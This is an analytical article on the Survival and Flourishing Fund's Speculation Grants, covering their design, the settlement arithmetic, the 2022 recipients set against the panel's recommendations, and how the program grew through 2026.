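# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2022 Speculation Grants and their recipients

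## How Speculation Grants worked when they began in 2022

Speculation Grants are fast charitable grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began making in 2022. A single person approves each grant, and a panel of evaluators judges it afterwards, in SFF's next ordinary funding round. The panel's judgment then raises or lowers that person's budget for further grants. All the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who co-created Skype.

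SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organizes their evaluation, and donors then decide what to give. Its stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, which covers much more than artificial intelligence. The donors' priorities guide the evaluators, who may also support other work. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received its money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded that charity and established SFF with Tallinn's support.

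### The ordinary round

SFF calls its main grant round the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". A small group of evaluators, called Recommenders, read the applications, discuss them and assign numbers to them. Five Recommenders did this for Tallinn in the first round of 2022, 2022-H1 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022).

For each application, a Recommender draws a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good each additional dollar would do. For example, a small charity might have an excellent use for its first $100,000, a worthwhile use for the next $100,000, and no sensible plan for anything beyond $300,000. Its curve would start high, slope down and reach zero at $300,000. The donor, or Funder, draws a similar curve for each Recommender to show how much money that Recommender should direct.

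The software then simulates spending the Funder's budget, $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the Recommender whom the Funder values most at that point, then to the application that ranks highest on that Recommender's curves. As an application receives more money, its next dollar is worth less, and the software starts allocating money to other applications.

This procedure favors strong support from one Recommender over mild support from all of them. If one of five Recommenders ranks a project above everything else in the round, it gets money from that Recommender even if the other four think it worthless. A project that all five find acceptable but nobody ranks near the top may get nothing, because the Recommenders spend their shares on projects they like better. SFF intends this, and warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

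A Recommender who dislikes a grant can argue against it in the discussions. If that fails, the Recommender can publicly disown the grant, and SFF marks it with an asterisk. The published list for 2022-H1 had one such mark, on $100,000 for the Earth Law Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for legal rights for nature. The recommendation still stood. The outcome does not bind the Funder, who can give to applicants that the process as a whole did not endorse.

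### Twenty people with budgets

SFF held these rounds twice a year, so a charity with an urgent need could wait months for an answer. In 2022 SFF and Tallinn chose about 20 volunteers and gave each of them a budget for approving grants between rounds. The budgets totaled about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, or roughly $200,000 a person. SFF called the volunteers "Speculation Grantors" and now calls them Speculators.

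One of them was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, whose budget matched the average. Aaronson (2022), in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, told his blog's readers that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute as he saw fit, and invited them to suggest charities.

Critch designed the system with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Austin Chen, Habryka recalled also working with SFF to build the S-Process, which is used in the ordinary round. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the fullest account of the grants' design. SFF last updated that page on February 28, 2025, by which time the program had about twice as many Speculators, so some details may be newer than 2022.

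To apply for a Speculation Grant, a charity completes SFF's full application form, which also enters it in the next S-Process round. SFF asks for more information in return for faster funding. In January 2022, Aaronson told charities that he could commit part of his budget to them only if they formally applied. His commitments also depended on no other Speculator funding the charity first.

A single Speculator then decides, without a vote, although SFF expects Speculators to tell one another what they have approved. An approval can come as soon as a week after the request, but SFF promises no deadline. SFF cautioned in its announcement that these grants might not fit its long-term vision, because individuals had picked them and no committee had checked them against the fund's values.

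The Speculator never handles the money. SFF pays most grants from its donor-advised fund, an account that Tallinn funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. By Aaronson's account, the recipient had to be a registered charity in the United States or Britain, though giving elsewhere was possible but difficult. A project without charitable status could name a charity to receive the money on its behalf.

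Some months later the Recommenders evaluate the same application alongside all the others. In 2022 a charity that no Speculator had chosen could still receive money at this stage.

For a charity that already has an early grant, SFF avoids paying twice. If the early grant was Y and the round recommends a total of Z, SFF recommends a further payment of

max(0, Z − Y)

which is the difference when Z is larger and nothing when it is not. The 2022-H1 results contain both cases. The Language Model Safety Fund, which received its money through a charity called the Players Philanthropy Fund, had two Speculation Grants that added up to $340,000. The round recommended $582,000, so a further $242,000 was due. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, had an early grant of $80,000, and the round recommended only $15,000. It was due nothing more, but it kept the $80,000.

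So if the panel likes a charity at least as much as the Speculator did, the early grant is an advance. If the panel likes it less, the charity keeps the excess, and Tallinn has given more than his Recommenders would have, $65,000 more in Foresight's case. SFF does not deduct the excess in later rounds, because it marks the deduction as settled once the round closes. But SFF points out that the charity risks its reputation if the Recommenders think poorly of the grant.

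### Impact futures

SFF uses the term "impact future" for a record of a Speculation Grant that will later change the Speculator's budget. The amount of the change depends on how the S-Process values the grant. The name comes from finance, where the payoff of a futures contract depends on a later price.

SFF explains the arithmetic with a hypothetical example in which a Speculator named Alice has a budget of $200,000. She recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute, and SFF pays it. Her budget drops to $150,000. SFF then records a $50,000 deduction against whatever the next round recommends for the Beta Institute, and an impact future in Alice's name.

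When the round closes, SFF runs the simulation again in an evaluation mode, with Tallinn as the only Funder and without the option of holding money back. The most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round counts as $1, and every other dollar counts as a fraction of that. The software then adds up the value of the first $50,000 for the Beta Institute. A total of 33,000 "first dollars" would mean that a dollar to the institute did, on average, about two-thirds as much good as the best dollar in the round. If Alice is also a Recommender, the software leaves out her numbers so that she cannot evaluate her own work.

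Tallinn then chooses a settlement budget, the total that he is willing to put back into the Speculators' budgets. SFF divides it among the grants in proportion to their value:

settlement value = first-dollar value × (settlement budget ÷ total first-dollar value of all the grants)

The fraction in brackets, the normalizer, is the same for everyone. In the example, Tallinn sets aside three times the grants' total first-dollar value, so the normalizer is 3 and Alice's impact future settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her new budget is $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000, which is more than she started with even though she has given away $50,000.

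Tallinn's choice affects how easily a Speculator's budget can grow. With a normalizer of 3, a grant needs to be only a third as valuable per dollar as the best funding in the round to increase the Speculator's budget, while with a normalizer of 1, no grant can increase it. The program as a whole expands if the settlement budget exceeds what the Speculators gave away and contracts if it falls short. Once Tallinn has set the settlement budget, the Speculators also compete with each other, since a higher valuation for one grant leaves less for the rest.

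Alice's budget is a spreadsheet entry that represents how far SFF plans to follow her suggestions, and the money is never hers. SFF calls the procedure a default that it may change. Alice is also free to back things that the S-Process is unlikely to value, if she is willing to let her budget shrink.

### An objection about harmful grants

In December 2022 Critch announced the program on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, in *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. A commenter saw a flaw in the incentives. If an impact future can never settle below zero, a Speculator who wants a bigger budget has reason to fund a project with a 10% chance of looking, by the next round, more beneficial than all the other Speculation Grants combined, even if it could do so much accidental damage that it is harmful on balance. The Speculator would lose no more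 from a catastrophe than from a wasted grant. The comment refers to "fd_value" and "settlement_budget", names that also appear in the 2025 version of the formula, which suggests that the formula has changed little since.

The premise seems right, because SFF caps the value of a dollar at $1 and makes no provision for values below zero. A grant that the Recommenders consider disastrous would then cost the Speculator the same as one they consider useless.

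But the ceiling also limits the possible gain from a gamble. With Alice's normalizer of 3, a $50,000 grant can settle at $150,000 at most. A 10% chance of that is worth $15,000, far less than the $50,000 that leaves her budget. She would need a better than one-in-three chance of a top rating to expect a gain. Such gambles may well exist. At a 40% chance, the expected settlement is $60,000, regardless of how much harm the grant could do in the other 60% of cases.

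In the more extreme case the commenter had in mind, the ceiling offers less protection, because the best dollar in the round sets the scale for all the others. Suppose the settlement budget is $1.5 million and the other Speculation Grants are worth 450,000 first dollars. If a risky $50,000 grant merely equals the best of the round, the total is 500,000 and the normalizer is 3, as before. If the Recommenders instead rate it ten times as valuable as anything else, the other grants shrink to 45,000 first dollars on the new scale, the total falls to 95,000 and the normalizer rises to almost 16. The risky grant then settles at about $789,000. A 10% chance of that is worth about $79,000, which is more than the $50,000 granted.

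So the objection holds for the case it describes, but only if Recommenders are willing to enter values that far apart and Tallinn keeps the settlement budget the same. According to SFF's description, Tallinn chooses the budget after the valuation, so he could respond to an unusual result by setting aside less. But that would cut every other Speculator's settlement in the same proportion.

The argument also depends on the Speculator caring about the size of the budget, as the commenter acknowledged. Speculators are volunteers, and a larger budget gives them only more influence over Tallinn's giving. They have reputations to lose, and SFF does not have to follow their recommendations.

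The commenter also worried that a project needs only one Speculator's approval to get funding. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Even if 19 of the 20 Speculators decline a dangerous project, the last one may still fund it. The commenter argued that the formula might even make this worse, because a Speculator who expects all the others to refuse can hope to collect most of the settlement budget alone. The later evaluation is a weak safeguard, partly because the S-Process is designed to follow its most excited participants, and partly because the charity has had the money for months by then. Neither Critch nor Habryka had replied to the comment under the post by April 2026.

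## The 24 grants on SFF's list and how the first 2022 round judged them

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement page lists 24 Speculation Grants totaling $1,705,000. They went to 20 organizations, three of which received more than one grant. Each Speculator could act alone, so the list has no common theme. The recipients include AI safety researchers, a caving society, a charity for families affected by prison, and a math program in Ghana.

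The table adds repeat grants together and compares them with the recommendations of the 2022-H1 round. Each recommended total includes the early grant. "Not listed" means that the organization does not appear in SFF's published results for the round.

| Organization | Speculation Grants | Field | 2022-H1 recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Model Safety Fund | $340,000 (two grants) | AI safety | $582,000 |
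| Silent Cry, Inc. | $250,000 | Support after prison and violence | Not listed |
| Effective Institutions Project | $190,000 (three grants) | Decision-making in institutions | Not listed |
| Second Foundation | $180,000 | Science outside academia | Not listed |
| PARPA | $110,000 | Ambitious technology research | Not listed |
| Convergent Research | $100,000 | New kinds of research organization | $389,000 |
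| Roman Yampolskiy's research group | $100,000 | AI safety | Not listed |
| Foresight Institute | $80,000 | Emerging technologies | $15,000 |
| 1Day Sooner | $75,000 (two grants) | Medical trials and pandemics | $500,000 |
| Mathematics Foundation of America | $57,000 | Precollege education | Not listed |
| Topos Institute | $50,000 | Mathematics research | $397,000 |
| AddisCoder | $30,000 | Precollege education | $5,000 |
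| Maine School of Science and Mathematics | $30,000 | Precollege education | $5,000 |
| Eugene Math Circle | $30,000 | Precollege education | Not listed |
| Cave Exploration Society | $20,000 | Caving | $5,000 |
| Modern Agriculture Foundation | $20,000 | Meat grown from cells | Not listed |
| Summer Science Program | $13,000 | Precollege education | Not listed |
| MISE Foundation, Ghana | $10,000 | Precollege education | $5,000 |
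| Number Champions | $10,000 | Precollege education | Not listed |
| The Art of Problem Solving Initiative | $10,000 | Precollege education | Not listed |
| **Total** | **$1,705,000** | | **$1,903,000** |

### What the money supported

Only two of the 20 organizations, the Language Model Safety Fund and Roman Yampolskiy's research group, worked mainly on AI safety. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that people may be unable to control advanced AI. Together the two organizations received $440,000, about 26% of the money. A generous count that included the Foresight Institute and the Topos Institute, which do some research relevant to AI, would raise the share only to a third.

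More money, $520,000, went to five organizations working on science and technology in general. Convergent Research sets up "focused research organizations", teams that work on one scientific problem for a limited time. MIT traces the idea to the doctoral thesis of Sam Rodriques, who called for a structure "like a company, but nonprofit and dedicated to science". PARPA took its name and approach from ARPA, the US defense research agency that funded the early internet. Topos studies the mathematics of complex systems. The group also includes the Foresight Institute.

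The fifth, Second Foundation, is harder to identify from its name. Cause IQ's *Second Foundation (SF)*, an entry in a database of American nonprofits, describes a group formed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022, with the physicist Seth Lloyd as a director. The entry lists a $180,000 grant from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where the Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps its donor-advised fund. This is almost certainly the organization that SFF funded, since the amount and the payer both match. According to Charity Navigator's *Second Foundation Inc*, its mission is to give people a place outside academia to exchange ideas, and it makes videos that popularize science.

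The largest single grant, $250,000, went to Silent Cry, a New York charity. According to Charity Navigator's *Silent Cry*, it serves people affected by the criminal justice system and violent crime with counseling, mental health services and help returning from prison. This work has no obvious connection to existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* gives a limit of $200,000 per Speculator for early grants, so this one would have needed either two Speculators or an exception. SFF does not say which it was or who chose the charity. Cause IQ records an earlier grant to Silent Cry of $14,000 from Median Group, a research nonprofit that was itself recommended for $250,000 in 2022-H1. The earlier grant does not identify the Speculator, but it shows some contact between Silent Cry and the groups that SFF funds.

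The remaining recipients have little in common. The Effective Institutions Project tries to improve how powerful institutions make decisions. 1Day Sooner represents volunteers for vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect participants. The Modern Agriculture Foundation, a Canadian group, promotes meat grown from animal cells. The Cave Exploration Society's *Exploration, Research & Teamwork* describes the society as a Massachusetts nonprofit that cavers formed in 2019. The society lends equipment to its members and leads its own expeditions. It planned to provide rope for another group's 2019 expedition to a cave in Turkey more than 900 meters deep.

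SFF lists the purpose of every grant as "general support" and gives no reason for any of them. It notes in a disclaimer that individuals, not a committee, selected the grants. A $20,000 grant for caving is therefore evidence that one Speculator liked the idea, but little evidence of SFF's or Tallinn's priorities.

### How Scott Aaronson chose

The eight education groups in the table, which received $190,000, are an exception, because Aaronson chose them and publicly explained why.

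When Aaronson asked his readers for proposals in January 2022, he had several causes in mind, including endangered species, climate change, pandemics and advanced math education. He ruled out AI risk because he thought others at SFF already covered it well and he would have no advantage there. He also excluded quantum computing, his own field, because it had plenty of funding from governments and companies. His grants make up 11% of the money, so his decision to leave AI risk to others explains only a little of the list's variety.

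He received more than 20 proposals and announced the results on February 4. Aaronson, in *Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant WINNERS!*, wrote that he had decided to spend the entire $200,000 on a single cause, science and math education before college. His nine choices were:

- $57,000 for Canada/USA Mathcamp, a summer camp for teenagers, mainly to pay for COVID testing so that it could meet in person again
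- $30,000 for AddisCoder, which teaches computer science to high-school students in Ethiopia, to help it start a similar program in Jamaica
- $30,000 for the Maine School of Science and Mathematics, a boarding school in a rural part of the state
- $30,000 for the Eugene Math Circle in Oregon, which had just lost its funding, to keep it open for another year
- $13,000 for the Summer Science Program, which gives high-school students experience of research
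- $10,000 each for the MISE Foundation in Ghana, for Number Champions, which coaches British children who struggle with math, for Bridge to Enter Advanced Mathematics, which runs summer programs for underserved students in American cities, and for Powderhouse, a new school in Massachusetts

Eight of the nine match SFF's list to the dollar. SFF lists two of them under the nonprofits that run them: Mathcamp under the Mathematics Foundation of America, and Bridge to Enter Advanced Mathematics under the Art of Problem Solving Initiative. Only Powderhouse is missing. Aaronson had made his commitments conditional on a formal application to SFF, so the school may never have completed one.

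Aaronson considered climate change, the survival of liberal democracy, pandemics and poverty more important causes than math camps, but he thought that protecting the opportunities of gifted students "probably cracks the top ten". Some of his friends put AI first, and he could not confidently say they were wrong. That week DeepMind had announced AlphaCode, an AI system that could compete with human programmers, and OpenAI had announced a system that proved competition math problems.

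Aaronson's argument was mostly about where he could make a difference. He had spent years in math and computer science education and trusted himself to judge programs there, but not in global health. The programs also had so little money that $10,000 was often a windfall. Alex Altair, a former student who proposed the Maine school, said it had about 130 students. He also said it had recently celebrated raising more than its $12,000 target; Aaronson's grant was two and a half times that target.

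SFF also required every recipient to complete the full application. Aaronson doubted that a large health or environmental charity would go to that trouble for another $20,000, but a math circle about to close would. The requirement may therefore have led a Speculator with a modest budget to favor small organizations, whatever their field.

Aaronson also wanted the grants to serve as a public political statement. He objected to a California plan that he believed would keep able students away from advanced math, and to universities dropping standardized admissions tests.

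One reader worried about favoritism, since Aaronson had attended Mathcamp at 15 and knew the people behind AddisCoder. He replied that 43.5% of the money had gone to programs he already knew, which matches the combined share of Mathcamp and AddisCoder, and the rest to programs he hadn't known. He also argued that personal knowledge was a reason to trust his judgment. Both points are fair, though the second would justify almost any grant to a friend. A panel that evaluates the grants afterwards helps because its members are less likely to have the same connections.

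The posts about the first grants attracted another funder, a family foundation. Aaronson was advising it when he published *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!*, a second call for proposals, later that year. A commenter, Daniel Paleka, objected that the United States already offered gifted students far more than other countries did, so the money would do more good almost anywhere else. Aaronson answered that the foundation could give only to charities registered in the United States, although those could work abroad, and that he knew of American programs with far too little money. The objection also applies to the first grants, since about $140,000 of the $190,000 on SFF's list went to programs based mainly in North America.

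The funder turned out to be the Packard Foundation. Aaronson reported in *WINNERS of the Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!* that the foundation gave $225,000 to PROMYS, another math camp, and $30,000 to AddisCoder. He also confirmed that his first round had supported Mathcamp and had given AddisCoder the same amount.

### Matching the list to the round

SFF's list has no date, but its amounts connect it to the 2022-H1 round, whose results show earlier Speculation Grants in parentheses. Nine organizations have such a figure, and all nine are on the list with matching amounts. Where SFF paid a grant in parts, the results give the total. For example, the list has $150,000 and $190,000 for the Language Model Safety Fund, and the results have $340,000. The list has $50,000 and $25,000 for 1Day Sooner, and the results have $75,000.

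The dates also indicate that SFF probably made most or all of the 24 grants in the first half of 2022. Charities that wanted an early grant before 2022-H1 had to ask by February 21, a little over two weeks after Aaronson announced his choices, and SFF planned to distribute the round's money by the end of June. An EA Forum page cites the round's results as of June 2022. The list's introduction gives the Speculators' combined budget as about $4 million, whereas by December SFF put it at about $10 million.

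### Four increases and five small recommendations

The Recommenders recommended more for four of the nine organizations than the Speculators had given them. 1Day Sooner had the largest increase. It already had $75,000, and the round recommended a total of $500,000, so it was due a further $425,000. The Topos Institute went from $50,000 to $397,000, Convergent Research from $100,000 to $389,000, and the Language Model Safety Fund from $340,000 to $582,000. Together, the recommendations for these four came to $1,868,000, more than three times their $565,000 in early grants. All four recommendations were among the ten largest of the round, and Topos won another $653,000 in the next one.

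Only one of the four worked mainly on AI safety. The others worked on medical trials, mathematics and the organization of science, so the panel was willing to give large sums to work outside AI.

The panel recommended less for the other five than they had already received. AddisCoder had received $30,000 on Aaronson's recommendation and the panel recommended $5,000, so it kept the $30,000 and received nothing more. The figures were the same for the Maine school. The panel also recommended $5,000 each for the MISE Foundation, which had received $10,000, and the Cave Exploration Society, which had received $20,000. It recommended $15,000 for Foresight, which had received $80,000. Together the five had received $135,000 more than the panel recommended, and Foresight accounted for nearly half of that.

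The four recommendations of $5,000 were the smallest in the round, followed by one of $13,000 for a vaccine project. The identical amounts look more like tokens of mild approval than careful estimates of what each organization needed, but SFF does not explain them. The four recommendations made no practical difference, since all four organizations already had more than that.

A charity could receive a low recommendation even if the panel valued the early grant, because the recommendation depends on how the charity compares with everything else the money could fund. Suppose the last dollar the round spent was worth 50 cents on SFF's scale, on which the best dollar counts as $1. If AddisCoder's next dollar after the first $5,000 was worth 45 cents, the software would allocate it elsewhere. But a Speculator whose grant was worth 45 cents per dollar could end up with a larger budget if Tallinn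 was generous with the settlement budget. SFF's results do not include settlement values, so readers cannot tell from them whose budgets grew.

Aaronson's budget probably shrank. Only three of his eight grants on the list appear in the results, with recommendations totaling $15,000, compared with the $70,000 those three had received. He had chosen a cause he did not expect to rank first, and the Recommenders seem to have ranked it even lower. The Packard Foundation was looking specifically for education programs, and it thought AddisCoder was worth another $30,000. The two funders could easily have agreed about the program's quality but disagreed about the importance of its cause.

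The Speculators also passed over much of what the panel liked best. The published results list recommendations totaling $8,588,000 for 32 organizations, and the nine with early grants account for 22% of that total. None of the three largest recommendations went to an organization with an early grant. The largest was $1,274,000 for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. This is weak evidence against the Speculators' judgment, because they were supposed to fund charities that could not wait, and some of the other organizations may never have asked for early money.

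### Eleven organizations missing from the results

Eleven of the 20 organizations do not appear in the results. They had received $970,000, or 57% of the money on the list. They are four of the five largest recipients (Silent Cry, the Effective Institutions Project, Second Foundation and PARPA), Yampolskiy's group, the Modern Agriculture Foundation and five of Aaronson's education programs.

These organizations may be missing because the Recommenders valued them too little to recommend anything, but there could be other reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) gives the results for the second half of the year, which SFF describes as "most" of its final recommendations. SFF says it may add grants later as details become clear, and may fail to complete some for logistical reasons.

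Logistics seem unlikely to explain why these organizations are missing. SFF had already paid them, and it published the $5,000 recommendations even though those required no payment, so it would be odd to leave out similar ones. PARPA's case also suggests that the panel considered at least some of the missing organizations. PARPA won $200,000 in the second half of 2022, and SFF showed no early grant beside that figure. Since SFF deducts an early grant only in the next round, PARPA's $110,000 early grant had probably already come up in 2022-H1 without earning a recommendation that SFF published.

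SFF's total payout provides a rough check on whether the published results omit any organizations. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the round distributed $8.063 million. The published recommendations called for $7,988,000 in new payments after deductions for early grants. If SFF's total counts only new payments, organizations missing from the results received at most $75,000. However, SFF may have calculated its total differently, and the check cannot detect a recommendation that was no larger than the early grant, since it would have led to no new payment.

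How much of the Speculators' money went beyond what the panel wanted depends on the 11 organizations whose recommendations are uncertain. If the panel recommended at least as much for each of them as its early grant, only $135,000 of the $1,705,000, about 8%, exceeded the recommendations. If it recommended nothing for any of them, $1,105,000, or 65%, did. The evidence favors the higher end of that range, which would mean the panel endorsed little more than a third of the money, although it wanted to give some of the organizations that received that third several times as much.

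## The second half of 2022 and the program's growth since

At least six more recipients got Speculation Grants in the second half of 2022. They are not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of 24 and appear only in the results of the 2022-H2 round, where the fund put each early grant in parentheses beside the recommendation.

| Recipient | Activity | Speculation Grant | 2022-H2 recommendation | Due after the round |
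|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the forum LessWrong | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Rationality Meetups | Supports local gatherings of LessWrong readers and similar groups | $140,000 | $140,000 | $0 |
| Center for Election Science | Campaigns for ballots on which people can approve of several candidates | $50,000 | $437,000 | $387,000 |
| Pronatalist.org | Encourages people to have more children | $50,000 | $482,000 | $432,000 |
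| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | Independent researcher and blogger | $13,680 | $25,000 | $11,320 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Studies technology and relations with China | $13,645 | $10,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$667,325** | **$2,094,000** | **$1,430,320** |

None of the six is an AI safety laboratory, although LessWrong hosts much of the field's discussion and the Oxford lab works partly on AI policy. The two recipients with the largest proportional increases have no close connection to AI. The panel recommended almost nine times the early grant amount for the Center for Election Science and almost ten times for Pronatalist.org.

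Lightcone's $400,000 probably came from at least two Speculators, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) keeps the first half's limit of $200,000 per Speculator. SFF does not disclose who approved the money. Lightcone is the organization of Oliver Habryka, who helped design the Speculation Grants. Lightcone, Rationality Meetups and Van Nostrand all received their grants through the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. These three grants make up 83% of the $667,325, so most of this money went to recipients with much closer ties to SFF than those who received the first half's grants for caving or math camps.

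For Rationality Meetups, the panel recommended exactly what the Speculators had already given. This could happen if the project had asked for $140,000 and the Recommenders saw no use for more. The Oxford lab was the only one of the six to receive more than the panel recommended, and it kept the extra $3,645.

### A record without the failures

Five of the six recipients won at least as much from the panel as they had received early. In the published results for the first half, only four of 20 organizations did. This difference does not show that the Speculators had become better at choosing.

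For the first half of 2022, SFF published a list of Speculation Grants regardless of what the panel later decided. For the second half, only the panel's results are available. These name organizations that won a recommendation, so they would omit any Speculation Grant to an organization that didn't. Eleven of the first half's 20 recipients are missing from that round's results, and readers of those results would not know about their grants without SFF's list.

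In its results for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists early grants of $275,000 each to Orthogonal, an AI safety research group, and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. SFF's panel recommended nothing for either. The grants are in the table only because a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, had recommended money for both recipients, and SFF published the two sets of results together. There was no second program in 2022, so similar grants would not have appeared in that year's results.

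The Speculators could have afforded many more than six grants. They had started the year with about $4 million, and the first 24 grants used $1.7 million of it. The number of missing grants can't be determined from SFF's total for the round, because SFF rounds that total to $10 million, about $450,000 more than the sum of the published amounts.

A fairer comparison uses only the results of both rounds. Nine recipients of early grants appear in the first round's results, and the panel recommended more money for four of them. In the second round, it recommended more for four of six. These numbers are too small to reveal much about the Speculators' judgment, and the share of failures missing from the results may have changed between the rounds. The recipients of early grants won 22% of the recommended money in both rounds.

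### Two recipients that came back

Two organizations from the first half's list also received funding in the second half, though neither was listed with a new Speculation Grant. PARPA, which the first panel had apparently not funded, received $200,000, and the Topos Institute received $653,000.

The panel's opinion of an organization can change quickly. In the second half of 2023, Topos received another early grant, of $70,000, but the panel recommended only $4,000. Topos may have needed less by then, but SFF also brings in different Recommenders for each round and tells rejected applicants that new people may see their work differently. An impact future settles on the judgment of one round's panel, so PARPA's early grant of $110,000 might have looked like a success if the second panel had judged it.

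### After the collapse of FTX

Critch posted *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* on the EA Forum on December 3, 2022. He wrote that many organizations had recently emailed SFF to ask about fast funding, and that the Speculators' combined budget had reached about $10 million.

Three weeks earlier, on November 11, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major funder of effective altruism, and organizations counting on FTX Future Fund grants suddenly had to find money elsewhere. Critch did not mention FTX in the announcement, but Tallinn had doubled the Speculators' budgets in response to the sudden need, and the news of the increase was addressed to FTX's grantees in particular. Nonlinear, a group that offered those grantees emergency payments under $10,000, later stopped taking applications and referred people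 to SFF and other funders.

FTX's collapse was a reason for the larger budgets, and very probably for many of the emails. But doubling the original $4 million would have raised it only to $8 million, so some of the increase must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from settlements after the year's rounds.

The collapse almost certainly did not prompt the six grants in the table. Charities had to request early money for the 2022-H2 round by August 23. SFF expected to make most decisions by September 7 and to pay most of the grants by October 11, a month before the bankruptcy.

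The larger budgets did not necessarily mean that Tallinn would give more in total, since a successful early grant is mostly an advance. But Tallinn and SFF's other donors did give much more. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* reports that the next round distributed $21 million, against an estimate of $10 million.

Most of the individuals who had lost FTX funding could not benefit, because SFF pays only charities and projects that a charity hosts.

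### Lightspeed Grants

Individuals got a better chance at funding in the summer of 2023, when Lightcone Infrastructure started Lightspeed Grants with Tallinn as the main funder. The program accepted applications from individuals and projects without a charitable sponsor. The application form was short and meant to take an hour or two.

Lightspeed used SFF's Speculators to make faster grants. Applicants could ask for a decision within 14 days instead of 60, and Speculators could approve these "venture grants" from their existing SFF budgets. Lightspeed's evaluators would judge the grants at the end of the round and adjust the budgets accordingly. Through Lightspeed, Speculators could now fund people whom SFF's own rules excluded.

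The organizers began with $5 million for the round and recommended $9.62 million. SFF ran its own round at the same time and announced both together, with an expected total of $21.29 million.

In the combined results, twelve recipients had Speculation Grants totaling about $3.7 million, more than five times the amount visible a year earlier. The largest, $885,000, went to SERI MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

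The Speculation Grants again exceeded the panels' recommendations for Tallinn's money, by a total of about $1.73 million across the table, or 47% of the grants' value, even counting Lightspeed's recommendations. Some recipients whose grants exceeded the recommendations were due large sums from another funder. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received an early grant of $577,000 but was recommended for only $60,000 of Tallinn's money through SFF. In the same round, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, was to give it $769,000.

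The results again list an early grant of $13,645 to the Oxford China Policy Lab, this time beside a recommendation of $1,000. Either the lab received the same unusual amount twice or SFF counted the 2022 grant again. The second explanation seems more likely, although it would conflict with SFF's later description of the rules, under which a deduction does not carry over to another round.

### Forty Speculators

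By February 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million. The number of Speculators had doubled since 2022, and their average budget had risen from $200,000 to $500,000. SFF called a $400,000 budget typical, so a few Speculators probably had much more.

Eighteen of the Speculators had agreed to let SFF publish their names, and most of them are known for work on AI. They include Critch, Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The list also includes Roman Yampolskiy, whose research group received $100,000 in the first half of 2022, so at least one person had gone from receiving these grants to approving them. Aaronson is not on the list, but more than half of the Speculators remained anonymous.

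By then, companies could also receive grants. SFF's donor-advised fund still paid most of the grants, while a related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, handled some of the others with Tallinn's money.

### A condition for entering the round

The larger change was that, by February 2025, an applicant needed a Speculation Grant to be sure that an S-Process round would consider it. In 2022, most of the organizations that won money in the S-Process had no Speculation Grant. SFF probably introduced the rule after 2023, since most of the organizations that its panel recommended in the second half of that year are listed without one.

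Under the 2026 procedures of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. Evaluating the others is optional, which saves Recommenders time. A Recommender can add one of these other applications to the round by "whitelisting" it, but SFF says this is rare.

SFF adds that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. This is a share of evaluated applications, not of all applications. For example, if 1,000 organizations applied, Speculators approved 100 of them, and Recommenders whitelisted another four, 96% of the 104 evaluated applications would have a Speculation Grant, but only 10% of applicants would have received one. SFF does not publish the number of applicants it turns down, so an applicant's chance of receiving a grant is unknown.

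A single enthusiast deciding alone can still fund a harmful project, but the rule adds another risk because a project that excites none of the Speculators will now usually not reach the Recommenders. This matters most for unfamiliar causes, because the S-Process favors projects that one evaluator loves, and that evaluator may never see an application that the Speculators passed over.

Speed has also become less central to the program. Speculators can approve a grant up to two weeks after the application deadline and still get the applicant into the round, so they can wait to compare all the candidates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote in March 2026 that charities typically receive the money within about 20 business days of approval, but that checks by the donor-advised fund can add one to three months.

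For 2026, SFF created separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own Recommenders, and gave Speculators the added task of indicating which round should consider an application. They can send an application to one of these rounds even if the applicant did not request it. The same Speculators serve every round, so people chosen mostly for other expertise may decide which animal charities a panel of animal welfare specialists reviews.

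SFF now expects Speculators to balance its mission and Tallinn's priorities with their own reasoning. In 2022, Aaronson understood that he could distribute his budget as he saw fit. The new wording is still loose, but much more money now depends on Speculators' decisions. SFF estimated that the main round of 2026 would distribute $14 million to $28 million, but it put the expected total at $63.64 million when it finalized the recommendations.

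SFF has not added a long-term check on grants as the program has grown. It generally does not track what recipients do after a grant, so a Speculator's budget still depends on how promising the work looks to a panel a few months later.

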